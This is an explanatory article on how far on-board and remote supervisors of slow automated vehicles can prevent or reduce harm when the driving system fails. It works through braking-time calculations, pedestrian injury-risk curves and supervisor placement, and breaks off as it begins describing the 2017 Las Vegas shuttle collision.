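# How far human supervisors can limit harm when slow automated vehicles fail

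## Slow automated vehicles, their supervisors and the difference between preventing and limiting harm

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle without a human driving. A slow automated vehicle is one that such a system drives at up to about 40 km/h (25 mph), whether it is designed for low speeds or just moving slowly at the time. Many of these vehicles have a supervisor, a person on board or at a distance whose job is to watch or assist the vehicle and who can influence its motion. Supervisors cannot prevent every failure, but they may still be able to reduce harm when it is too late to avoid it. How much they can reduce harm is a separate question from whether they can prevent it, though people often confuse the two.

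### The vehicles

Passenger shuttles are the clearest example of slow automated vehicles with human supervisors. *Low-Speed Automated Vehicles (LSAVs) in Public Transportation* (Coyner, Blackmer and colleagues, 2021) describes shuttles with four to ten seats and some standing room that travel at about 15 mph (24 km/h), mostly on campuses, in office parks and on other simple routes. They need no driver but typically carry an attendant who helps passengers and oversees safety. A National Academies case study describes a pilot in Arlington, Texas, where the shuttle had a top speed of 15 mph but averaged 8 mph (13 km/h) because it shared a path about ten feet wide with cyclists and pedestrians. An attendant rode on board, and staff also monitored the shuttle from an operations centre.

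A shuttle with passengers weighs roughly two to three tonnes, but other slow vehicles can be much lighter or heavier. A pavement delivery robot weighs a few tens of kilograms and moves at walking pace, while delivery pods built for the road weigh around a tonne and can reach 40 km/h. Driverless tractors weigh several tonnes or more and work fields at perhaps 5 to 15 km/h. A large mining haul truck weighs several hundred tonnes when full and can exceed 50 km/h on a haul road, so it counts as slow only while manoeuvring near a loader or dump point. Robotaxis are cars of about two tonnes that can travel at normal road speeds, but they count as slow when crawling through a queue or pulling over for a passenger.

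A shuttle and a haul truck both outweigh a pedestrian many times over, so the severity of the first blow depends mainly on impact speed, the vehicle's speed at the moment of contact. Mass matters more when a wheel rolls over someone, or when the vehicle hits another vehicle or a building. A 400-tonne truck at 10 km/h has the same kinetic energy as a two-tonne car at about 140 km/h.

### Who is driving

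Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's engineering standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It covers motor vehicles on publicly accessible roads, which excludes a tractor in a field, but its terms describe such vehicles well enough. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision, and they differ in who does which part of the work.

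| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road and responds to it | Who copes with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request or when a fault is evident |
| 4 | System | System | System |

At Level 2 the human is the driver throughout and has to watch the road continuously. At Level 3 the human may stop watching but must stay receptive. SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having monitored it. When a Level 3 system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene and must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. At Level 4 anyone aboard is a passenger, and the system also handles its own failures as long as it stays within its operational design domain (the conditions its designers built it for, such as one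 campus in daylight).

A shuttle with an attendant fits this scheme awkwardly. The level describes what the designers intended the system to do, so a Level 4 vehicle on test remains Level 4 even when a test driver sits ready to intervene. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the level whether anyone is watching. J3016 reserves the verb "supervise" for drivers at Levels 1 and 2. The attendant on a Level 4 shuttle is a supervisor in the ordinary sense, although by definition a Level 4 vehicle does not need one. The levels also describe only technical roles, and each country's law determines who is legally responsible for a collision.

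The level of automation affects how far a supervisor can override the system. An override is a human command that replaces what the automated driving system is doing, such as a stop, a steering input or a permission to proceed. A Level 3 system must give up control when the human asks for it. A Level 4 system may delay handing over control, for instance until the vehicle is out of a tight curve, and its designers may prevent people from driving the vehicle at all. Some vehicles without driving controls have an emergency stop lever, which makes the system either find a safer place to stop or halt the vehicle in its path.

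### On board and at a distance

An on-board supervisor rides in the vehicle and may have anything from a single stop button to a full set of controls. Remote supervisors do one of two jobs. In remote assistance, they give advice or permission while the automated driving system continues to drive. In SAE International's example, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane; the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, they steer, brake and accelerate over a data link. Latency, the delay in carrying images to the remote supervisor or commands back to the vehicle, affects remote driving far more than remote assistance.

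Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, divide the vehicle's processing into sensing, planning and acting, and distinguish driving from assisting by where the human's input enters. The person is driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or to the brakes and steering, and assisting if it enters at the sensing or planning stage. The distinction doesn't depend on the person's equipment. Someone using a steering wheel may still be assisting, because the vehicle could treat a turn of the wheel as a hint about which way to go round an obstacle.

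A plain remote stop is probably the most useful command for limiting harm, but it doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. SAE International defines remote assistance as help that lets a trip continue, which describes getting a stuck vehicle moving but has little to do with stopping a moving one. Some researchers use a third term, remote intervention, for commands that start a safe stop, deactivate the system or release the vehicle to move. Shi and colleagues themselves classify deactivation by someone who spots a defect as remote assistance. However the stop command is classified, it can help a person in front of the vehicle only if the supervisor has it and is looking at the right screen.

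### The minimal risk condition

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 2, the driver brings the vehicle to this state. At Level 3, the human on standby does so if they judge it necessary, and at Level 4 the system does it.

Despite the name, J3016 does not require a "minimal risk condition" to be the safest stop possible, and a Level 4 system may reach it by halting in its current lane. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the system can reach given its faults. The *expected* condition is the state a working system would reach in the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are the same, since no driver,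 human or automated, could get the vehicle to the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the vehicle can still roll, but the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in a live lane. That stop is the best this system can do, but it is still a failure because it falls short of the expected condition. Without the distinction, any stop the system manages would count as minimal risk by definition.

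The gap between the two conditions is one place where a supervisor could plausibly help, because a person with a clear view and a means of steering might get the vehicle to the shoulder. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives an immediate halt as a suitable response for a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance). That will often be right, but a halt can create hazards of its own, so the gap can matter even at low speed. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which stationary automated vehicles blocked traffic or emergency crews.

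International rule-makers now use the more modest phrase "mitigated risk condition". Guidance text for the United Nations rules on automated driving describes possible end states ranging from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot, according to summaries in *ADS* (2026) and related entries in GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle regulations. SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the reporting rules do not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reaches this condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place.

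### From failure to help: a timeline

Whether a supervisor prevents harm or only limits it depends on when the intervention takes effect. Seven moments are enough to describe most collisions.

| Moment | What the supervisor can do | Prevention or mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The failure begins | Nothing specific, though earlier caution, such as a lower speed, may already be helping | Either, depending on what follows |
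| 2. The failure becomes visible, or the vehicle sends a warning | Notice it | Neither yet |
| 3. The supervisor notices | Choose an override and give the command | Neither yet |
| 4. The override takes effect | Slow, stop or steer the vehicle | Prevention if no harm follows, mitigation if contact follows but does less damage |
| 5. Contact occurs | Stop the vehicle if it is still moving | Mitigation |
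| 6. The vehicle comes to rest | Keep it still, look for anyone underneath, call for help, warn traffic | Mitigation |
| 7. Help arrives | Tell the rescuers what happened and make sure the vehicle cannot move | Mitigation |

Prevention means acting early enough that no collision or other harm occurs. Mitigation means acting too late to prevent harm but in time to reduce it. The same action can do either, depending on when it is taken. For example, a shuttle's system may fail to detect a person stepping off a kerb. If the attendant presses the stop button early enough, the shuttle stops before reaching the person and nobody is hurt. If the attendant presses it half a second later, the shuttle hits the person, but at a lower speed than it would have without braking. Pressing it after contact may still keep a wheel from reaching the person on the ground. How much a late press reduces harm depends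 on speed, distance and brakes.

The moments do not always come in this order. Contact can happen before the supervisor has noticed anything, and then only the last rows of the table apply. Takeover time runs from moment 2 to the supervisor's first effective control action. A remote supervisor loses time at both ends of this period because information about the failure and the supervisor's command both arrive late. Some harm involves no contact, such as when a vehicle blocks an ambulance. In these cases, the fifth moment is the start of the delay.

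A simple count of collisions doesn't show when a supervisor has made one less severe, because it is still recorded as a collision. Collisions that supervisors prevent leave little record, perhaps a log entry about an emergency stop.

### Failures with and without a warning

Failures differ greatly at the second moment on the timeline. The vehicle detects and reports some of them. If a radar unit stops working, for example, the system registers the fault and slows the vehicle while it alerts the supervisor. The supervisor then usually has a few seconds to respond and a fair idea of what is wrong.

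A silent failure is one that the vehicle does not detect, so the supervisor gets no warning. The system may misclassify a pedestrian as a shadow, or misjudge the vehicle's position by half a metre, and keep driving normally. The only sign is the vehicle's behaviour on the road, which sometimes looks normal until just before contact. To catch such a failure, the supervisor has to be watching already, with some expectation of what the vehicle should be doing. Receptiveness in the Level 3 sense does not help, because the vehicle raises no alarm.

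Some faults are obvious to people in the vehicle even though they produce no warning. SAE International expects a Level 3 user to respond to a burst tyre, for example, which noticeably pulls the vehicle sideways. A remote supervisor cannot feel that pull, so the designers would have to convey it some other way. J3016 partly addresses this by allowing a Level 3 vehicle to have a remote standby human only if that person can detect evident faults as well as requests to intervene.

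At Level 4 the system monitors its own performance, and J3016 does not require anyone else to do so. A silent failure is by definition one that this self-monitoring has missed. Only someone the Level 4 definition does not require, such as the shuttle attendant, could catch it before contact.

### Three views of the supervisor

People who design, run and regulate these vehicles disagree about what a supervisor is worth, and their positions fall roughly into three groups.

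One side argues that low speed makes it easier for a supervisor to limit harm. A slow vehicle covers less ground while the supervisor reacts, needs less road to stop, and hits people with less force if it does hit them. The supervisor's mistakes also matter less, since a needless stop at 13 km/h mostly causes a few seconds' delay and some annoyance. On this view, an attendant with a stop button is a simple safeguard that does not depend on the software being right. The argument is strongest when the failure develops gradually and visibly, as when a shuttle drifts towards a parked van. It is weaker when a child runs out three metres ahead, because the time available depends on distance as well as speed.

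Those on the opposing side focus on the supervisor's limits. Watching a machine that almost never fails is dull, and attention wanders. When the machine does fail, the supervisor has to notice the failure, understand it, choose a response and find the control in whatever time remains. Supervisors also add errors of their own. They may stop a vehicle that was about to clear a hazard, steer it into something else, or tell it to proceed when it was right to wait. J3016 includes a note that designers may bar users from taking over a Level 4 vehicle in order to reduce crash risk, which partly reflects this concern. People who hold this view can still consider supervisors useful, but they think a tired attendant on an ordinary afternoon would have been too late to stop most of the collisions that others imagine supervisors preventing.

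The third view is that the vehicle should reach safety by itself, with people only advising. German law comes close to this. According to Shi and colleagues, it requires a Level 4 vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it meets a technical fault or the edge of its permitted area, and then to inform a "technical supervisor". The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or suggest another, but the vehicle must check the manoeuvre and may reject it if it would put someone at risk. The supervisor generally does not have to watch continuously. The new United Nations rules also put the burden on the vehicle and its manufacturer. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers will have to run audited safety management systems, show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring performance after deployment. One part of these rules, the draft regulation on vehicle approvals,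 is still pending. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026.

This arrangement suits failures that the vehicle detects but is weak against those it misses. A system that has failed to detect a pedestrian will not request help, and it will check any suggestion from the human against the same faulty picture of the road. Germany's technical supervisor may deactivate the vehicle, but a supervisor who is not watching has no reason to do so until it is too late to prevent harm. Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads, under an ordinance limited to five years.

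Much of this argument is about prevention, but a supervisor who prevents few collisions can still be worth having. Someone who reacts half a second too late to prevent any collision may still slow the vehicle enough in some of them that the person hit suffers a broken leg instead of a fatal injury, or may keep the vehicle from moving off with a person underneath it. The same supervisor may also cause a few collisions that the vehicle would have avoided on its own. Which of these effects is larger depends on quantities that can be measured or calculated, starting with time.

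## Calculating how much time there is and what a late intervention is worth

Suppose a person is standing d metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at a steady speed v, and the automated driving system has failed to detect them. The supervisor notices and orders a stop. The delay t runs from when the failure becomes visible until the brakes act, so it includes the takeover time, any latency on a remote link and the response time of the brakes. The vehicle then slows at a constant rate a.

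### Three outcomes

During the delay the vehicle covers vt metres, which leaves d − vt metres for braking. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Comparing the two distances gives three possible outcomes:

- If t is at most d/v − v/(2a), the vehicle stops in time.
- If t is d/v or more, the vehicle reaches the person before the brakes act and hits them at full speed.
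- If t lies in between, the vehicle is braking but still moving when it arrives, and its impact speed is √(v² − 2a(d − vt)).

The last formula holds because each metre of braking takes the same amount, 2a, off the square of the speed.

A vehicle travelling at 25 km/h (6.9 m/s), about the top speed of a passenger shuttle, needs 6 metres to stop if its brakes slow it at 4 m/s². That is a firm stop, but well short of what a car can manage on dry tarmac. If a person is 12 metres ahead, braking must begin within 0.86 seconds, the time the vehicle takes to cover the other 6 metres.

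| Delay before the brakes act | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.86 s or less | No impact |
| 1.0 s | 10 km/h |
| 1.25 s | 17 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 21 km/h |
| 1.73 s or more | 25 km/h (no reduction) |

If a supervisor misses the deadline by only a tenth of a second, the vehicle still hits the person at 8 or 9 km/h. Brakes remove the same amount of energy in every metre, and each extra tenth of a second of delay takes away the same number of metres of braking. The energy left at impact therefore rises in proportion to the delay, from zero at the deadline to the full amount when the brakes come too late to act at all. Kinetic energy is ½mv² for a vehicle of mass m and speed v, so impact speed is proportional to the square root of the energy left, and it rises steeply at first and then more slowly. A quarter of the way from the deadline to the point where braking has no effect, the impact speed is already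 half the original speed.

### The mitigation interval

The mitigation interval is the gap between the latest delay that prevents the collision and the shortest delay that makes braking useless. It lasts at most v/(2a), a limit that does not depend on the distance to the person. Results differ greatly at other speeds, even with the person still 12 metres ahead and the same brakes.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Longest delay that prevents contact | Delay after which braking is useless | Mitigation interval |
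|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.0 m | 3.97 s | 4.32 s | 0.35 s |
| 25 km/h | 6.0 m | 0.86 s | 1.73 s | 0.87 s |
| 50 km/h | 24.1 m | None | 0.86 s | 0.86 s |

If a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and the person is 12 metres away when the failure becomes visible, the vehicle hits them at 35 km/h even if the brakes act instantly. The interval at that speed would be 1.74 seconds if the person were far enough away, but at 12 metres half of it has already passed.

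The slow vehicle does better in this table partly because it takes longer to cover 12 metres. We can remove that advantage by placing the person 1.73 seconds ahead at every speed, which means 4.8 metres at 10 km/h, 12 metres at 25 km/h and 24 metres at 50 km/h. We then assume that the supervisor's delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. That spread is invented, and real delays bunch together and have a long tail, but it is enough to show the pattern.

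| Speed | Collision prevented | Impact speed reduced | No effect before contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| 25 km/h | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 50 km/h | 0% | 61% | 39% |

The supervisor is too late to help in the same share of cases at all three speeds. In the remaining cases, the supervisor's help is mostly prevention at 10 km/h and entirely mitigation at 50 km/h.

When a vehicle is slow, its supervisor has a better chance of avoiding a collision but less chance of softening one that can no longer be avoided. Intervening half a second too late to prevent a collision at 25 km/h still reduces the impact speed to about 19 km/h. At 10 km/h, the same delay means the intervention achieves nothing before contact, because the last chance to prevent the collision comes less than half a second before impact.

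Partial mitigation at low speed does happen, though. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, in which a child ran out from behind a tall SUV into the path of one of the company's robotaxis. The car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit the child. In Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If both had braked equally hard, the formulas imply that the human's brakes would have acted a quarter to half a second later, depending on the deceleration. The model describes a driver with a foot near the pedal. An attendant who first has to decide that the system has missed someone would probably be slower.

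Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes about as much road as braking from 16 mph to a standstill, so if the car had been doing 16 mph at the same spot, it would have stopped at roughly the point where it hit the child. The US vehicle safety regulator's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The car had no safety operator on board, and the child had minor injuries.

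### Moving people, weaker brakes and steering

Braking can save someone in the road even if the vehicle doesn't stop, because people in the road are usually walking or running, and a later arrival gives them more time to get clear. If braking at deceleration a reduces the speed from v to u at impact, the vehicle arrives (v − u)²/(2av) seconds later than it would have without braking. In the worked example, braking after a delay of 1.0 second makes the vehicle arrive 0.31 seconds later. Someone walking at 1.3 m/s covers 40 centimetres in that time, which could be enough to clear the corner of the vehicle. If braking starts after 1.5 seconds instead, the extra time lets them walk two centimetres.

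The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows the effect at a higher speed. An Uber test car under automated control hit a person wheeling a bicycle across the road at night while the supervisor behind the wheel was not watching. Griffiths and Van Staveren (2023), two collision reconstruction specialists, calculated that the car was travelling at 69 km/h and that the pedestrian needed less than one more metre to clear its path. They estimate that an average driver could have seen the pedestrian 2.8 seconds before impact, started braking 1.5 seconds later and stopped about a metre short. Their figures imply braking of about 8 m/s², at which the car had to start braking 1.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. If the pedestrian needed only half a metre, the driver could have started braking about two tenths of a second later, just under a second before impact, because the pedestrian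 would have cleared the path as the car slowed.

Movement therefore turns some reduced impacts into near misses, which makes partial mitigation even rarer. Braking can also cause a collision, because the vehicle may still be in the way of someone who would otherwise have crossed behind it. People who move can also appear at very short range. If a child runs out three metres ahead of a vehicle doing 10 km/h, the brakes must act within 0.73 seconds to prevent contact. At 25 km/h the vehicle reaches the child in 0.43 seconds and could not stop within three metres even if it braked immediately.

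Weaker brakes lengthen the mitigation interval but leave less time to prevent contact. If the vehicle in the worked example brakes at 2 m/s², the interval doubles to 1.74 seconds. The vehicle then needs just over 12 metres to stop, so even an instant response would narrowly fail to avoid contact. With a delay of 1.0 second, the impact speed is 19 km/h instead of 10. Brakes that build up gradually have a similar but milder effect, and adding half the build-up time to t approximates it well.

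Wet leaves or worn tyres can weaken braking, and a designer may also limit it to protect standing passengers. *Bus Safety Standard* (Dodd, Knight and colleagues, 2022) compares the pedestrians that automatic emergency braking on London buses would save with the passengers it would injure, using more than a million kilometres of driving data and 300 incidents recorded on bus cameras. Maximum braking gave the best overall result. It left bus passengers slightly worse off, but the gains for pedestrians, who are more likely to suffer serious or fatal injuries, were much larger. Shuttles carry fewer people at lower speeds, so the balance there could differ. Still, the London result is a reason not to make a supervisor's stop button brake gently by default.

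A vehicle needs √(2y/b) seconds to steer y metres sideways at a sideways acceleration b, whatever its forward speed. Moving one metre at 3 m/s² takes 0.82 seconds. Braking to a stop from speed v at a deceleration a has to begin v/(2a) seconds before the vehicle would otherwise arrive. At 4 m/s², that is 0.35 seconds at 10 km/h and 1.74 seconds at 50 km/h. The steering and braking times are equal at about 24 km/h. Below that speed, braking can start later than steering and still avoid the person, while above it steering can start later if the road alongside is clear. The comparison overstates how well steering works at very low speed, where a vehicle's turning circle may not allow a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s².

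Supervisors may steer rather than brake. In a driving simulator study of 40 people in the Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019), more than three quarters of drivers steered and accelerated after taking over from a failed system, and a third of those believed afterwards that they had braked. The simulated speeds were 55 and 65 mph, where swerving makes more sense than at shuttle speeds. If supervisors do the same at low speeds, the braking formulas will overstate what intervening achieves, and an accelerating vehicle could hit someone faster than if nobody had intervened.

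### From impact speed to injury

To estimate how much a lower impact speed reduces the chance of injury, researchers fit curves relating the two to data from real collisions. They usually grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where level 2 is moderate (such as a simple broken bone or a concussion) and level 3 is serious (such as a broken bone that has come through the skin). A person's grade is that of their worst single injury.

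The most recent American curves come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 collisions in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. Investigators had reconstructed the impact speeds from evidence such as event recorders and how far the pedestrian travelled through the air. Such databases over-represent severe collisions, so Monfort and Mueller weighted the cases to match the national mix of injuries. For comparison, Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, reduced a German set of curves to formulas that depend on speed alone, averaged over the ages of pedestrians in US crashes. The figures below come from the two sets of formulas,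 for an average adult and, in the American case, a vehicle of average height.

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse (US / German) | Serious injury or worse (US / German) | Death (US / German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 12% / 23% | 3% / 3% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| 21 km/h | 25% / 36% | 8% / 6% | 0.3% / 0.6% |
| 25 km/h | 31% / 42% | 11% / 8% | 0.4% / 0.8% |
| 40 km/h | 61% / 64% | 33% / 21% | 3% / 3% |
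| 50 km/h | 78% / 76% | 55% / 35% | 8% / 7% |

The printed coefficients are rounded, which shifts some results slightly. Monfort and Mueller themselves give a 10% risk of death at 50 km/h.

Road safety researchers often call an impact speed safe if it carries no more than a 10% risk of serious injury. Monfort and Mueller put that limit at 24 km/h. Autoliv, a maker of airbags and seat belts, puts it at 25 km/h on the basis of the German work. For Britain, the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) recommends a lower maximum of 10 mph (16 km/h) where pedestrians or cyclists are especially numerous or vulnerable. A shuttle at full speed is therefore near the limit of what these researchers accept, even if nobody brakes.

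Estimates of the risk of death vary far more. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, pooled 20 studies and estimated a 5% risk at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. The American and German formulas give only about 1% at 30 km/h. Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers chose their collisions. A database that contains every death but only some of the minor injuries makes every speed look deadlier than it is, and only five of the 20 studies corrected for this. Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias.

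The studies differ much less on how fast the risk rises with impact speed. Each extra 1 km/h raises the odds of death by 11% in the pooled analysis, 13% in the American data and 9% in the German. Reducing the impact speed by 10 km/h therefore divides the odds of death by between 2.4 and 3.4, whichever study is right about the risk at a given speed. The risk seems to rise at a similar rate for cyclists. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) fitted police records of injuries to both groups and found almost the same effect of collision speed.

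The risk of serious injury rises sharply with age. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, an average vehicle at 25 km/h has about a 7% chance of seriously injuring a 25-year-old and a 24% chance of seriously injuring a 75-year-old, so a supervisor who slows it to 10 km/h removes much more risk for the older person. Vehicle height matters less at shuttle speeds. At 24 km/h, a car of typical height has a 9% chance of causing serious injury and a typical pickup has an 11% chance, but at 56 km/h the chances are 52% and 91%.

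All of these curves are least reliable at low speeds, where slow vehicles operate. The middle half of the 202 American collisions had impact speeds between 19 and 61 km/h, so only about 50 were slower than 19 km/h, and Monfort and Mueller left out everything under 5 km/h. People rarely call the police after a harmless bump, which pushes the estimates upwards. The curves also never reach zero. At an impact speed of zero, the German formula still gives a 14% chance of moderate injury and the American one 5%. So differences of a percentage point or two below about 15 km/h mean very little.

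### What the late stop buys

In the worked example, the American formula gives a person hit at 25 km/h about an 11% chance of serious injury. If the supervisor intervenes after a delay of 1.5 seconds, the risk falls to 8%, and after a delay of 1.0 second it falls to 3%. Late intervention therefore helps most when the supervisor only just misses the deadline for preventing the collision.

In the earlier example, the supervisor's delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, and the person is 1.73 seconds ahead. Out of 100 such failures at 25 km/h, about 11 would end in serious injury if nobody intervened. The supervisor would prevent about four of these injuries, half by avoiding contact and half by reducing the impact speed. At 10 km/h there would be about three serious injuries, and the supervisor would prevent one or two, nearly always by avoiding contact. At 50 km/h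 there would be 55, and the supervisor would prevent about 13, all by reducing the impact speed.

Intervening before contact reduces harm most in fast vehicles, because there is more harm to prevent and more time to prevent it. But slowing the vehicle from 50 to 10 km/h before anything goes wrong cuts the number of serious injuries from 55 to three, even without a supervisor. If an operator has to choose between an extra attendant and a lower speed limit, the lower limit will often protect the people in front of the vehicle better.

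### Harm that impact speed does not measure

The curves cover only impacts in which the front of a passenger vehicle hits an adult who is free to move away. The vehicle's weight hardly affects that first impact for a shuttle or a truck, but it matters for a light vehicle. A 2.5-tonne shuttle that hits a 75-kilogram person and carries them along keeps 97% of its speed, whereas a 50-kilogram delivery robot would keep only 40%.

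The vehicle's weight also matters when the person cannot move away. A pedestrian who is free to move gains about 1.8 kilojoules of kinetic energy when hit at 25 km/h. A 2.5-tonne shuttle rolling at 5 km/h carries about 2.4 kilojoules, and if it pins someone against a wall, their body may have to absorb most of that. The motor can also keep pushing after the impact. A risk curve for pedestrians who are free to move gives almost no risk of death at 5 km/h, which is far too low for someone trapped between a shuttle and a wall.

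The harm from being run over depends on weight in a similar way. Each wheel of a 2.5-tonne shuttle carries roughly 600 kilograms, and it presses down just as hard at walking pace as at full speed. Whether the wheel reaches the person depends on where they fall, how much clearance the vehicle has and how soon it stops. In Queensland, Australia, Griffin, Watt and colleagues (2014), in *Incidence of paediatric fatal and non-fatal low speed vehicle run over events*, counted 1,611 cases over eleven years in which vehicles moving at up to about 30 km/h injured or killed a child under 16. Of these children, 26 died, most of them under five, and 896 of the survivors spent at least 24 hours in hospital. That is a death rate of 1.6%, well above what the American formula gives for an adult at any speed up to 30 km/h. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the Queensland count omits children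 who needed no treatment and Monfort and Mueller left out children altogether. Even so, low speed clearly gives little protection to a small child near a wheel. Road safety researchers sometimes set these cases aside. *Is 30 km/h a ‘safe’ speed?*, a study of Swedish accidents, explicitly excludes them when it describes pedestrian deaths as rare in slow traffic.

The curves may also fit shuttles poorly, because they come from vehicles with bonnets and most shuttles have flat, upright fronts. Soica and Benea, in *Influence of Autonomous Vehicle Front-End Geometry on Pedestrian Injury Redistribution*, simulated impacts at 40 km/h and found that flat fronts reduced the risk of head injury, because the person no longer swung up onto the bonnet and windscreen. But the force on the chest rose sharply, in one design to more than 15 kilonewtons, about the weight of a small car. Tall fronts also tend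 to throw people forwards instead of lifting them, which leaves them lying in the vehicle's path. The seconds after contact may therefore matter more for a shuttle than for a car.

A head that drops freely from 1.6 metres hits the ground at about 20 km/h, whether the vehicle that knocked the person over was travelling at 5 or 15 km/h. For an elderly person, the fall can be the worst part of the collision, and reducing the vehicle's impact speed helps only if it prevents the fall.

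Emergency braking can make passengers fall even without a collision. In Columbus, Ohio, a passenger fell from a seat when a shuttle made by the French company EasyMile made an emergency stop from 7 mph (11 km/h), Insurance Journal (2020) reported. The US regulator suspended passenger service on 16 of the company's shuttles. The risk to passengers depends on how hard the vehicle brakes and how suddenly the braking begins. Dodd and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people standing without a handhold began to lose their balance at only about 0.5 m/s², an eighth of the braking in the worked example. Passengers on real buses cope with far more, presumably because they hold on and see stops coming. In an earlier London study, almost three quarters of the falls happened when braking peaked at 5 m/s² or more. An emergency stop that prevents a 10 km/h impact with a pedestrian may still cause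 a standing passenger to fall.

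## Placing a supervisor on board and choosing the controls

In the worked example, the supervisor could only command a stop, and the result depended on how late the command came. For a supervisor on board, part of the delay is the time it takes to reach the control. An attendant who has to step across the cabin to a button can lose half a second, which may be enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Even when the supervisor presses the button promptly, stopping may not help.

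### Where the supervisor sits or stands

An on-board supervisor may ride in the driver's seat, in the front passenger seat or in the cabin of a shuttle that has no driver's seat.

| | Driver's seat | Front passenger seat | Shuttle cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Road ahead and mirrors | Road ahead, but mirrors angled for someone else | Varies with where the attendant stands and who is in the way |
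| Within reach | Wheel, pedals, gear selector, horn | Whatever the developer adds, such as a stop button; the wheel at a stretch | Stop buttons on the wall; a handheld controller, if it is to hand |
| Possible actions | Everything a driver can do | Usually just a stop | An immediate stop, or slow manual driving after a change of mode |
| Other duties | Ideally none | Notes and system checks, sometimes passengers | Passengers, doors, questions, fault reports |

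A supervisor has the most options in the driver's seat, where a foot can rest near the brake. This position also requires the least training, because years of ordinary driving have made the controls familiar. The National Academies describe this arrangement in slow vehicles at Fort Bragg, a US Army base in North Carolina, where a robotics company fitted small passenger shuttles with automated driving equipment. In the first phase, a person drove the shuttles. In the second, the driver became a safety operator, who intervened only in an emergency or when the vehicle seemed to be making an error.

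Tesla put employees in the front passenger seat when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025. A monitor there sees the road ahead almost as well as a driver does but cannot reach the pedals. Some developers could add a second brake pedal, as in a driving instructor's car. Without one, the monitor has to press a button, use a screen command, or grab the wheel from the side, where it is hard to steer accurately.

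Test crews often include a second person who is not expected to drive. A guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE International, recommends at least two people on board during early testing (AVSC, 2019). A co-driver takes notes, watches the system's status and talks to the control centre, so the test driver can concentrate on safety. The co-driver should also warn the driver of any hazard, whereas a monitor who rides alone in the passenger seat can see the same hazards but has no driver to warn.

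Shuttle attendants have the most competing duties. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) lists the tasks of attendants on a shuttle made by the French company Navya. They welcomed passengers, checked that the vehicle was working, reported faults to a control centre and looked after the safety of people inside and outside. They also started the shuttle in automated mode, requested stops, and opened and closed the doors. The shuttle carried 32,827 riders in 1,515 hours of operation in Las Vegas, or about one new passenger every three minutes.

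In Arlington, attendants also logged passenger numbers and stops in an online form. Once, a group of baseball fans began shaking the vehicle with passengers inside, and the attendant got out to calm them down. This was sensible, but an attendant outside the vehicle cannot reach a stop button on the cabin wall.

### The Las Vegas collision

On 8 November 2017, the Navya shuttle in Las Vegas was on its first day of carrying the public around a 0.6-mile loop. It had no steering wheel or pedals. Seven passengers were aboard, along with an attendant who supervised it for the transport company Keolis. He had driven coaches for about three years, and engineers from France had helped train him on the shuttle.

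Shortly after noon, the shuttle turned into a street where a delivery truck was reversing into an alley. The truck driver saw the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. The shuttle had detected the truck at 45 metres and began to slow at 30. Its designers had programmed it to stop three metres from any obstacle in its path.

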